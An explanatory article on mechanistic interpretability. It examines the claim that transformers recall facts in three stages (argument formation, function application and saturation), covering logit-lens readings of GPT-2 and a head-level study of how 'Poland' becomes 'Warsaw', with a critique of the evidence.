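# Argument formation, function application and saturation: the three stages of relational recall in transformers

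## What is the three-stage claim, and what terms does it rest on?

Argument formation, function application and saturation are names for three successive stages in the way some language models recall a fact. These models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers and output a probability for every word that could come next. The layers learn to do this during training, without anyone writing the rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the layers compute, and the three stages are one of its proposals. They describe how a model gets from a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" to the word "Warsaw".

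Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) proposed the three stages in a May 2023 preprint, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They looked at which word scores highest after each layer, not only after the last. When GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 24 layers, is asked for the capital of Poland, the top words in the early layers are unrelated to the question. Later, "Poland" ranks first for a few layers. This stage is argument formation, the argument being the item the question asks about. "Warsaw" then replaces "Poland" at one layer (function application) and stays first through the remaining layers (saturation). The preprint reports the same sequence for most combinations of six models, with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and three tasks: naming capitals, capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense. NAACL, a computational linguistics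 conference, published the peer-reviewed version in June 2024.

The three-stage claim is partly a description of which word ranks highest at each layer. It is also an interpretation, that the model computes something like get_capital(x) = y, with the early stage putting x in place and the next stage applying the function to it. The interpretation could be wrong even if the description is right, because "Poland" might rank highest before "Warsaw" does without the later layers using it.

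### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). The model turns the token at each position in the prompt into a vector, which is a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium. Each layer changes all of these vectors. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a position by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column, called an unembedding vector, for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

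Training pushes the vector at each position towards predicting the next token, so if a prompt ends in "A:", the answer comes from the vector at the colon. That vector starts out as the vector for a colon. "Poland" appears a few tokens earlier, so if the colon's vector comes to encode "Poland", some component must have moved that information there.

Only attention heads can do that. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head at position i outputs

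$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

where x_j is the vector at position j, W_OV is a matrix that training has fixed, and the weights a_{i,j}, which add up to one, determine how much each position contributes. The sum stops at i, so a position gets nothing from the text after it. Models with this restriction are the "decoder-only" transformers, and GPT-2 is one. The other component of a layer, the feedforward network or FFN, takes no input from other positions at all. It multiplies one position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

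Neither component replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it, attention first:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Merullo and colleagues write only the second step, x_(i+1) = x_i + FFN(x_i), and omit attention because they are interested in the FFN. But when they describe a particular layer in detail, they specify that the FFN acts on the vector after attention has added its output.

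Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The final vector is the starting vector plus everything that each head and FFN added, so the logit of "Warsaw" splits into one contribution per component. Just before the unembedding, a normalisation step rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, but the split still holds if that factor is treated as constant.

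An FFN can also lower the logit of "Poland" by adding an output that points away from that token's unembedding vector. The switch to "Warsaw" could therefore in principle come from raising one logit, lowering the other, or both. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that, at least in GPT-2 and one smaller model, tokens reach the top mainly because FFN outputs raise their logits.

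### The logit lens, and what it means for a layer to "represent" a token

The residual stream has the same width from the first layer to the last. One can therefore take the vector after any layer and feed it to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as though the model ended there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this trick in 2020 and named it the logit lens:

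$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

Here h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, and LayerNorm is the normalisation: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a scale and a shift that training has fixed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a neat way to see what the formula assumes. The model's true output is

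$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U$$

where the sum collects whatever the remaining layers add. Setting that sum to zero gives the logit lens, which is to say the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers did nothing.

Merullo and colleagues call the method early decoding and compare it to adding print statements throughout code. Their written formula, softmax(Ex), where E is the unembedding, has no normalisation step. Geva and colleagues also omit normalisation, and report that their findings hold when they include it.

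It is a bit surprising that the lens gives sensible output at all. A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, compensate for the rotation in the next, and compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then return gibberish. This does not happen in GPT-2, and nostalgebraist gives two reasons. First, each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the vector in the coordinates it came in. Second, the usual training method penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work on other models. Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on several model families, including BLOOM, the largest model in the 2023 preprint, and trained a correction for each layer, called the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) repeats the warning that middle layers may use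 different subspaces from the final one.

For Merullo and colleagues, a layer "represents" a token when that token has the highest probability in the decoded distribution. The everyday sense of the word is much wider, and a list of top tokens can miss information that the model already has. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a text repeats a phrase about the word "plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time. When the lens is applied at the last position, the word appears only in the very last layers, although the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the model earlier. It is also possible to infer too much from a top token, because, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions, a token that ranks high at layer 10 may give way to another later on.

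So GPT-2 Medium's early layers may have processed the question even though their top-ranked words are unrelated to it, and "Poland" ranking first doesn't prove that the later layers work on it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens to a different kind of transformer, calls its lens results "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs them with experiments that alter the vectors. The interpretive half of the three-stage claim needs experiments of that kind.

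### Rank and probability

Plots of the stages use four quantities. A token's logit z is its raw score. Softmax converts this score to a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. The token's rank is its position when the vocabulary is sorted by score, with 1 for the top token. Its reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank, so a token in tenth place has a reciprocal rank of 0.1. Merullo and colleagues plot the mean reciprocal rank of the argument and of the answer against the layer. The argument's curve rises and then falls, and the answer's curve crosses it while rising, forming an X.

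Rank and probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, and the lens gives these invented logits at three successive layers:

| Token | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 2.0 (50%, rank 1) | 0.9 (27%, rank 2) | 2.0 (5%, rank 2) |
| Warsaw | 1.8 (41%, rank 2) | 1.0 (29%, rank 1) | 5.0 (93%, rank 1) |
| Minsk | 0.0 (7%, rank 3) | 0.8 (24%, rank 3) | 1.0 (2%, rank 3) |
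| the | −1.0 (2%, rank 4) | 0.6 (20%, rank 4) | 0.0 (1%, rank 4) |

Between A and B, "Warsaw" moves from second place to first, so its reciprocal rank doubles, but its probability drops from 41% to 29%. Between B and C, its rank stays the same and its probability more than triples. "Poland" has the same logit at A and C, yet its probability falls from 50% to 5%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

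On a plot of ranks, the step from A to B would look like function application, although the four words are almost equally likely at B. The step from B to C would look like saturation, although layer C changes the distribution more than layer B did. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the term, use "saturation" for a single event, the FFN update that moves the model's eventual output into first place, where it stays. In their illustration, "dog" jumps from third place to first, past "cow" and "cat". Merullo and colleagues use the word for the layers after such an event, and add that the model stops updating its prediction there. An unchanged top token is not enough to show this, because the distribution can still change, as it does at layer C.

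Reciprocal rank also hides changes far from the top. With 50,257 tokens, a climb from rank 20,000 to rank 200 raises the reciprocal rank only from 0.00005 to 0.005, which is too small a change to see on a plot. The curve for "Warsaw" could therefore look flat in the first half of the network even if the token's rank improved considerably.

### Relations as functions, and the one-shot prompt

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. "Capital of" is close to a function, mapping Poland to Warsaw and France to Paris. It is also nearly one-to-one, since two countries hardly ever share a capital. Theorists like to assume this property. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), for example, assumes as many answers as subjects and treats every relation r as a one-to-one pairing, where r(s) is the answer for subject s. Many ordinary relations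 lack one or both properties. "Official language of" lacks both, because French is an official language of many countries and some countries have several official languages.

Writing the relation as a function is only a notational convenience unless we also claim that the model itself does something function-like. In the talk *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2024) contrasts two possible mechanisms. A model could have learned that "Warsaw" tends to follow when "Poland", "capital" and "of" occur together, with no general notion of capitals. Or it could infer from the example of France and Paris which function f the prompt calls for, and apply f to Poland. Both mechanisms output "Warsaw" here, but they differ in other cases because a function should be reusable, so the same computation should turn China into Beijing whatever the surrounding text.

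The precedent in the preprint's title is word2vec, a 2013 method that assigns each word one fixed vector. Adding one particular vector to any country's vector gives roughly the vector of its capital. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) describes an analogy more generally as a function that turns one word vector into another. In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed displacement d, so that Warsaw ≈ Poland + d and Beijing ≈ China + d. An FFN's update has the same form because it adds a vector to the residual stream. The claim about transformers adds that the country must already be in the stream at the right position for the addition to work, which is why argument formation is a separate stage.

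The prompts in these experiments are mostly one-shot, meaning they contain one worked example before the question. For capitals, the prompt asks for the capital of France, gives "Paris", asks for the capital of Poland in the same words, and ends at "A:". The example shows what form the answer should take. Without it (a zero-shot prompt), GPT-2 Medium still ranks "Poland" first in several late layers, but its final output is "The", presumably the beginning of a full sentence, and "Warsaw" never ranks first. The example matters even more in the capitalisation task, which asks for the colour of an object. The prompt gives the colour in lower case, and only the example's answer, "Silver", indicates that the output should start with a capital letter.

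### What the claim leaves open

Merullo and colleagues did most of their close work on GPT-2 Medium, which dates from 2019, and the newest of their six models is from 2022. Models with other designs and much more training may not go through the same stages. The stages may also depend on the relation. Pavlick's own slides include cases, such as a person's nationality or the kind of animal an anaconda is, in which the argument hardly rises at all.

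It is also unclear whether the model uses the argument once it becomes the top token. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, at the last position, information about the relation starts to control the output 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity does. The three stages could still be right, since the relation could arrive early and act late. But the order of the names, argument first and function second, may not match the order in which the information arrives. A top token that stops changing, as at layers B and C of the toy example, also doesn't show how much the last layers still affect the answer, or whether some other model might drop "Warsaw" after reaching it.

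## What happens at each layer when a model is asked for Poland's capital?

Merullo and colleagues noticed the three stages while studying how language models answer questions about coloured objects, and they report that most of their results first turned up incidentally in that work. Their paper then examines the pattern in two other tasks, naming capital cities and putting verbs into the past tense. The colour task is weaker evidence than the other two because the pattern was first noticed there.

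### The three tasks

The capitals dataset covers 248 countries and territories. Each prompt contains a worked example (France and Paris) followed by the same question about another country.

For the colour task, Merullo and colleagues used 200 prompts from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The sample prompt lists five objects on a floor, including a silver keychain, and gives the keychain's colour as "Silver". It then lists five objects on a table, each a different colour, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them, a sheet of paper. The expected answer is "Brown", with a capital B.

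The verbs also come from BIG-Bench and include regular and irregular ones. The sample prompt is "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I", and the expected answer is "abolished". Merullo and colleagues removed verbs whose present and past forms start with the same token, which left 1,567. They give no reason for this filter, but the method seems to require it. The logit lens at the last position shows candidates for the next token only, so if both forms started with the same token, the argument and the answer would share one curve.

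Words that span several tokens cause a related problem. GPT-2 splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so the lens's target is "Pur". Because "Pur" also begins other words, a high rank for it is weaker evidence that the model has reached the answer than a high rank for "Warsaw" is.

The argument is easy to identify in the capitals task because the country's name is in the question. In the colour task, the question is about a sheet of paper, and the model must find "brown" among five colours before capitalising it. Merullo and colleagues study only the last step, from "brown" to "Brown", and expect the rest of the task to involve other mechanisms. The argument in the colour task is therefore the result of an earlier computation, which doesn't quite fit their description of the argument as the subject the question asks about.

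The capitals task requires a fact about the world, while the other two require spelling and grammar. In all three, the argument appears in the prompt but the answer doesn't, so the model has to get the answer from its training.

### GPT-2 Medium, layer by layer

These are the top tokens at the last position of the Poland prompt, decoded after each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 19 is the twentieth.

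| Layers | Top token |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | ( |
| 1–5 | A |
| 6 | No |
| 7 | C |
| 8–11 | A |
| 12 | Unknown |
| 13 | C |
| 14 | St |
| 15–18 | Poland |
| 19–23 | Warsaw |

No decoding before layer 15 is recognisably about Poland or capitals. Merullo and colleagues describe the decodings of the first twelve layers as nonsense, and they don't read hints into "Unknown" or into "St", which could be the start of "Stockholm". "France" and "Paris" never rank first, although both appear in the prompt, so whatever brings "Poland" to the top is more selective than a tendency to repeat words from the prompt.

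A second version of the prompt uses Somalia and Mogadishu as the worked example. Again "St" ranks first at layer 14, "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. Two prompts are very few, but they suggest that the timing doesn't depend on the country in the example.

Merullo and colleagues also locate the switch within layer 19. On this prompt, the residual stream still decodes to "Poland" after the attention heads have added their output, and the FFN's output then changes the decoded token to "Warsaw".

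They place function application about two-thirds of the way through the network. In this example, the switch to "Warsaw" happens a little later, at the twentieth of 24 layers, or 83% of the way through. Two-thirds is roughly where "Poland" first becomes the top-ranked token.

When the prompt has no worked example, GPT-2 Medium's final prediction is "The". In the layer table in Merullo and colleagues' preprint, "Poland" ranks first at layers 18 to 22 for this prompt. It first ranks first three layers later than in the one-shot prompt, and it still does at layers where the one-shot prompt already has "Warsaw" on top. Failing to give the capital is probably common without an example, since GPT-2 Medium answers only 5.6% of such questions in the expected form.

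### Where each stage begins and ends

Merullo and colleagues count the residual stream as representing the argument when the argument is its top-ranked token. Argument formation runs from the first layer where this happens to the last, which is layers 15 to 18 for Poland. The definition sets no minimum probability, so "Poland" would count at 3% if every other token had a lower probability.

Function application is the reportedly abrupt switch from the argument to the output of the function. Observing it requires two successive readings, with the argument ranked first in one and the answer ranked first in the next. By this definition, a switch from an unrelated token to the answer is not function application. For example, when the prompt itself states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" directly replaces "St" as the top token at layer 16.

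Saturation is the stage in which the model has found the answer and its top prediction stops changing. It covers layers 19 to 23 if one includes the layer where the top prediction switches to "Warsaw", and 20 to 23 if not. One can identify it only after the fact, because a reading at layer 19 can't show that "Warsaw" will still be on top at layer 23. The term implies little about how long the stage must last, and a model that reached the right answer only at its final layer would have no later layers in which to observe saturation.

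The three stages cover only the last nine of the 24 layers. Merullo and colleagues give no name to layers 0 to 14 and write only that they see no movement there on the words of interest.

Except in the close look at layer 19, the readings come only after each layer's FFN, so they can also miss a stage. If the attention heads of some layer brought "Poland" to the top and the FFN of the same layer replaced it with "Warsaw", the readings would go from an unrelated token straight to "Warsaw", and argument formation would seem to be missing. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this is why the pattern looks clearer in models with more layers, which are less likely to fit the whole stage into one layer. This seems plausible, and decoding after every attention step would test it.

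### The X-shaped plot

A single prompt might be unrepresentative, so Merullo and colleagues also plot the mean reciprocal ranks described above, with one pair of curves for each model and task. They average only over prompts that the model answers correctly. They call the resulting X-shaped pattern argument-function processing.

In an invented example of how a crossing occurs, the argument reaches first place on prompt P but never ranks above tenth on prompt Q.

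| Layer | P: argument rank | P: answer rank | Q: argument rank | Q: answer rank | Mean reciprocal rank, argument | Mean reciprocal rank, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 17 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

At layer 18, for example, the argument's reciprocal ranks are 1 on P and 0.1 on Q, with a mean of 0.55. The answer's are 0.25 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.225. At layer 19, the argument's mean is 0.30 and the answer's is 0.75. Straight lines between these means cross a little under halfway between the two layers, at a height of about 0.45.

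This is a respectable X, but only prompt P went through argument formation. On Q, the answer overtook the argument between layers 17 and 18, while both were well down the ranking, and the argument was never the top token. An averaged plot therefore doesn't show what share of prompts go through the stages. A mean of 0.55 for the argument could come from half the prompts ranking it first and the rest ranking it very low, or from nearly all of them ranking it second. Counting the prompts on which the argument ranks first at some layer would give the share, and it would match the definition of argument formation more closely than the mean does.

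Including only correct answers also guarantees part of the plot's shape. The answer must rank first after the last layer, so its curve ends at 1. It starts near 0, since words like "Warsaw" rank low in the early layers. Any other word that rises above the answer in the middle layers must fall below it by the end, so the two curves will cross. The informative part of the X is therefore the argument's curve, particularly whether it rises before the answer's. The plots show only these two curves, and I would have liked a third for another word from the prompt, such as the country in the worked example, to show whether the rise is specific to the argument.

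The restriction also shrinks the sample. GPT-2 Medium gets 41% of the colour prompts right, so if that figure holds for the full set of 200, its curves are based on about 80 prompts. Using only successes is a reasonable way to study successful recall, but the plots leave out the failures. In some of those, the argument may form and then remain top-ranked, as it does for most of the late layers when the Poland prompt has no example.

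### What the lens shows and what Merullo and colleagues infer

On the Poland prompt, the lens's top token is "Poland" from layer 15 until the attention heads of layer 19 have added their output, and "Warsaw" from then on. Merullo and colleagues describe this in stronger terms, saying that the model prepares an argument, abruptly applies a function to it, and recognises that it has solved the problem.

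The word *prepares* implies that later layers use the argument, but the argument's rank alone can't show that. Some attention heads could copy the country's name to the last position while other components separately bring in information that favours "Warsaw". The lens would then show the same tokens in the same order, but the model would still answer "Warsaw" if someone deleted "Poland" from that position.

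Calling this step a *function* implies that the model applies a reusable operation rather than recalling memorised associations, a contrast drawn in Pavlick's talk. Averaging over all the countries doesn't distinguish the two, since a separate association for each country would also produce an X. A better test is to save the FFN's output on the Poland prompt and add it to the residual stream where the top token is "China". Merullo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, and it is their main evidence for calling the step a function.

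The top token always changes abruptly, because a token either ranks first or doesn't. Suppose the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "Poland" is −3, −1, 1 and 3 at four successive layers (invented numbers again). The difference rises by the same amount at each layer, but the top token changes only once, between the second layer and the third. The published paper plots this difference for the Poland prompt. Merullo and colleagues describe the increase as gradual and take it as a sign that several late FFNs push the prediction in much the same direction. If so, layer 19 is where the difference passes zero, and the layers around it may contribute about as much as it does.

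The claim that the model *recognises* it is done has the least support. GPT-2 has no component that checks whether the answer is ready, and all 24 layers run on every prompt. The claim could mean only that the layers after the switch add almost nothing, but a logit difference that kept growing after layer 19 would count against even that. Merullo and colleagues note that Geva and colleagues used saturation to end the computation early, but in that setup an outside program detected it, not the model.

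The interpretation may still be right. The same order of events appears in tasks as different as recalling capital cities and producing verb endings, which is some reason to look for a common mechanism.

### The preprint and the published paper

The preprint and the peer-reviewed version have the same layer table, three main tasks and definitions of the stages. In the peer-reviewed version, Merullo and colleagues changed how much they claim and added material.

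The preprint's abstract describes a key part of the mechanism as a "simple linear update applied by the feedforward networks". The published version changes this to a "simple additive update typically applied by the feedforward (FFN) networks". "Additive" is the better word because the FFN itself is non-linear. "Typically" allows for cases in which something other than an FFN makes the switch.

They also corrected the caption that explains saturation. In the preprint the model "stops updating the prediction", and in the published paper it "stops updating the top prediction", which is all the layer table can show. The main text of both versions still describes the model as no longer updating the token representation in the remaining layers, which is hard to accept as written given the logit curve printed beside that passage in the published paper.

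The published paper also adds an appendix on attention heads, which Merullo and colleagues speculate copy the argument to the last position. It adds six more relations as well, which led them to narrow their claim, and they now hold that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations.

One of the six tasks is forming the plural of nouns. The results there are mostly negative, and GPT-2 Medium seems to go through the stages only some of the time. In a caption, Merullo and colleagues promise to expand on this in the "camera ready paper", but the final version in the proceedings repeats the promise without the expansion. It is therefore unclear from the paper for which nouns the model goes through the stages, and whether the averaged curves for the three main tasks hide a similar mixture of prompts.

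## How does the argument reach the last position, and what turns it into the answer?

Merullo and colleagues speculated that attention heads bring "Poland" to the last position, and they traced the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" only as far as a single FFN. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for the individual components responsible for these steps in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. They number layers and heads from 0 and write L9H8 for head 8 of layer 9.

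The 225 prompts combine 15 sentence templates with 15 countries. A typical one is "As we all know, the capital of France is". The prompts have no worked example and all end in "is", so any difference between them at the last position must come from earlier tokens. They cover only 15 facts, all about well-known countries, so the test is narrower than one might expect from 225 prompts.

Lv and colleagues plot probabilities, whereas Merullo and colleagues plotted ranks. The country becomes visible at layer 9, where its probability can reach 50%, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Both probabilities then fall before the output. Lv and colleagues therefore search for components mainly in layers 9 and 10.

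### Tracing one head's effect

To test whether L9H8 helps the model answer "Paris", one can replace its output on the France prompt with its output on prompts about other countries and see whether the logit of "Paris" drops. Researchers call this activation patching. A drop is hard to interpret because the head may affect the logits directly or change what some later component does, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), another paper by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, explains.

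*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these two effects. One first runs the model on both prompts and records every head's output. One then reruns the France prompt, replacing L9H8's output with the one recorded on the other prompt and holding every other head at its France-prompt output. The change can now reach the end only through the residual stream and the FFNs, so a "direct" effect bypasses the other attention heads but may still pass through an FFN. A head that delivered only the word "France" would count as helping "Paris" if a later FFN turned "France" into "Paris".

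Lv and colleagues swapped in each head's average output over all 225 prompts, which blurs out the country and keeps whatever the prompts have in common. They measured the result as

$$\Delta\pi = \left(\frac{\hat{\pi}}{\pi} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where π is the capital's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, and π̂ is the same quantity after the swap. A large negative value means that the head had been helping. Two heads stood out on this measure, L9H8 and L10H0.

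### The heads that carry the country's name

Both heads give most of their attention weight to the country's name. To check that they also copy it, Lv and colleagues compared each head's attention weight on the country, for each prompt, with the inner product of the head's output and the country's unembedding vector, which is roughly what the head adds to the country's logit. The correlation is 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0, so when either head attends more to "France", its output tends to point more towards "France".

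L10H0 does this in other tasks too. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands someone a drink, so the model should continue with "Mary". They found three heads, including L10H0, that copy the name they attend to, and the same kind of correlation was above 0.81. L9H8 is more specialised. Lv and colleagues found it mainly active on prompts about countries, and inactive when the model had to name a product's developer.

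L9H8 brings the country and some information about its capital to the last position in one step, which complicates the order of the stages. Lv and colleagues call this partial function application. They multiplied the vector at the country's position by the head's W_OV matrix, which determines what the head copies, and decoded the result. Correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when the input was the country's plain embedding, before any layer had processed it.

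There is other evidence that GPT-2 Small has information about the answer early, at the subject's position. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave the model prompts that first misstate a fact and then ask for it. At the subject's position in the second sentence, the first FFN raised the average logit of the true answer from 0.90 to 1.93. An attention head that reads from that position can pick up part of the answer along with the argument.

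Path patching can't show which part of L9H8's output raises the logit of "Paris", because the swap removes the country and the capital together. The correlations don't show this either, since they measure only how well the head copies the country. A more selective experiment would delete just the component of L9H8's output along the country's unembedding vector and measure how far the capital's logit drops.

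It is also unclear what makes L9H8 attend to the country. Lv and colleagues tried to trace the cause and found many scattered heads, each with a very small effect. They suspect several routes work together, so when one is blocked another compensates.

The same heads remain important when the prompt contains one or two worked examples. In these prompts, L8H11 also moves the country's name to the last position, and the country and the capital become visible at layer 8 instead of layer 9. Another head, L8H6, attends strongly to the capital in the worked example, which may be what leads the model to predict the name of a city.

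### Splitting an FFN's output into parts

At layer 9, the FFN runs immediately after L9H8 has added its output. Lv and colleagues wanted to know what it does to that contribution, and approximated the FFN's output at the last position by a linear regression:

$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_{h=0}^{11} w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

Here a_h is the output of head h in the same layer and r is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Each w is a single number, and the intercept b is a vector of 768 numbers. The regression uses the same weights and intercept for all prompts. Lv and colleagues fitted each layer separately by minimising the squared error, and ran each fit four times, holding out a different quarter of the data each time.

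The FFN's output is added to the stream, so the stream ends up with (1 + w_h) times the output of head h. A weight of −1 would erase the head's contribution, and a positive weight amplifies it. At layer 9, only three of the 13 weights are positive: 0.08 for L9H8, 0.05 for the incoming stream and 0.04 for L9H2. The other ten range from −0.01 to −0.64 (L9H11).

Lv and colleagues conclude that the FFN makes L9H8's output stand out. After the FFN, the stream has 1.08 times L9H8's output but only 0.36 times L9H11's. The 8% boost is small, and L9H8 gains at least as much from the damping of other heads. The boost also applies to everything L9H8 adds, including its information about capitals, and not just to the argument.

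To test the approximation, Lv and colleagues replaced the FFN outputs with the fitted ones. The average final logit of the capital differed by 0.07 between the original and modified models (13.08 versus 13.15). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.21. If they used natural logarithms, the modified model gives the original model's predictions about 19% less probability on a geometric average.

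This is a decent match, but it isn't compared with anything simpler. All the prompts use the same question and end in the same word, so an FFN's output at the last position may hardly change from one prompt to the next. A regression with only an intercept might do nearly as well.

Lv and colleagues also report a fitting error of only about 1% in most layers, which looks better than it is. They divide the root mean squared error by the length of the output vector. If they averaged the squared error over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, they are comparing the typical error in one entry with the length of the whole vector. Dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the output vector would give a figure √768, or about 28, times larger. The error would then be 27% of the output's length at layer 10 and 43% at layer 9.

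The weights are also less stable at layer 10 than at layer 9. The weight for L10H8 varies between −0.33 and −1.43 across the four fits. This can happen when a head's output is almost the same on every prompt, because the regression then can't separate the head's contribution from the intercept, which the argument about layer 10 depends on.

### An output that decodes to neither word

The country is still more probable than the capital after the attention heads of layer 10 have added their outputs, but the capital becomes more probable after that layer's FFN. Merullo and colleagues found the same pattern inside layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium.

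When Lv and colleagues decoded the FFN's output on its own, both the country and the capital had a probability of about 0, although one would expect the output to look like "Paris".

This is less paradoxical than it sounds. Softmax on the FFN's output alone measures which tokens that output favours most, whereas the contest between "France" and "Paris" depends on the difference between two logits in the whole stream. If one treats the final normalisation as constant, the FFN's output m changes the capital's lead by m · (u_capital − u_country), where the u's are unembedding vectors. A small number can reverse a narrow lead. Some invented logits show how:

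| Token | Before the FFN | FFN adds | After the FFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 12.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| Paris | 11.5 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| of | −4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Decoding the middle column alone gives "of" a probability of more than 99.9% and "Paris" about 0.06%. But the FFN still moves "Paris" ahead of "France", and "of" stays far behind because it started so low.

Lv and colleagues measured the alignment of the real vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The FFN's output has a cosine of 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude, so both figures are within the range expected by chance.

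These averages are also hard to reconcile with the switch. A logit depends on the cosine multiplied by the length of the unembedding vector, so for the FFN to raise the capital's logit more than the country's, the capital's vector would have to be at least 1.4 times as long as the country's (0.048 divided by 0.034). But just before the FFN, the country has the higher logit, and the stream's cosine is 0.213 with the country and 0.197 with the capital, so the capital's vector must be less than 1.08 times as long. No single pair of words could meet both conditions with these figures. Averaging over 225 prompts can produce such a mismatch, and the final normalisation also applies a learned scale and shift that the cosines leave out. The FFN's effect may therefore vary a good deal from country to country, or depend partly on the normalisation.

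Lv and colleagues then looked only at the part of the output that can affect this contest. The two unembedding vectors span a plane. The matrix

$$P = M(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}$$

where M has the two vectors as its columns, projects any vector onto that plane and discards the rest. Within the plane, they compared the projected output with the direction u_capital − u_country, along which the capital gains on the country. The cosine was 0.361. They repeated the calculation for the intercept b of layer 10 alone and found 0.946. On their reading, the intercept is the part of the FFN that applies the function.

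### How much does a cosine of 0.946 show?

A cosine of 0.946 between two unrelated vectors would be very surprising in 768 dimensions, but much less so in a plane. It corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees, and a random direction in a plane falls within 19 degrees of a given one roughly 10% of the time. The cosine of 0.361 for the whole output corresponds to 69 degrees, and a random direction comes at least that close about 38% of the time.

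The chance of getting 0.946 by luck is probably lower than one in ten. Lv and colleagues report one figure, presumably an average over the 15 country–capital pairs, each of which has its own plane. For the average to be this high, the intercept must point roughly the right way for every pair. But the pairs aren't 15 independent tests, because the countries' unembedding vectors resemble one another, and the capitals' probably do too.

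The cosine of 0.946 with u_capital − u_country also suggests that the intercept both pushes the capital up and pushes the country down. If the two words' unembedding vectors are equally long and at most a right angle apart, an intercept that pointed exactly along the capital's vector, or exactly away from the country's, would have a cosine of at most 0.71.

Other tests give mixed support. The cosine stays at 0.944 when the templates put the country before the word "capital". It is 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 Large and 0.635 for naming product developers, and a random direction would match these 27%, 19% and 28% of the time. If these three results and the original one were independent, all four would occur by luck about once in 650 tries. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because Lv and colleagues moved the site of function application in GPT-2 Large from layer 22 to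 layer 27. The capital first takes a slight lead at layer 22, while at layer 27 the country's probability drops sharply and the intercept also lines up best. In Meta's OPT-1.3B, they describe a layer whose intercept points from "England" towards "not" and hardly at all towards "London".

A more basic limit is that the intercept is the same vector on every prompt. Apart from the effects of normalisation and the last layer, it raises "Paris" relative to "Tokyo" by the same amount whether the question is about France or Japan. It can favour capitals over countries, but it can't determine which capital is the answer. That most likely depends on what is already in the stream. It could be the country's own vector, which presumably lies closer to "Paris" than to "Tokyo" when the country is France. The intercept would then work like the fixed displacement in word2vec, moving any country to its capital.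 Or it could be the information about capitals that L9H8 brought along. The model needs the argument at the last position in the first case, but might not in the second.

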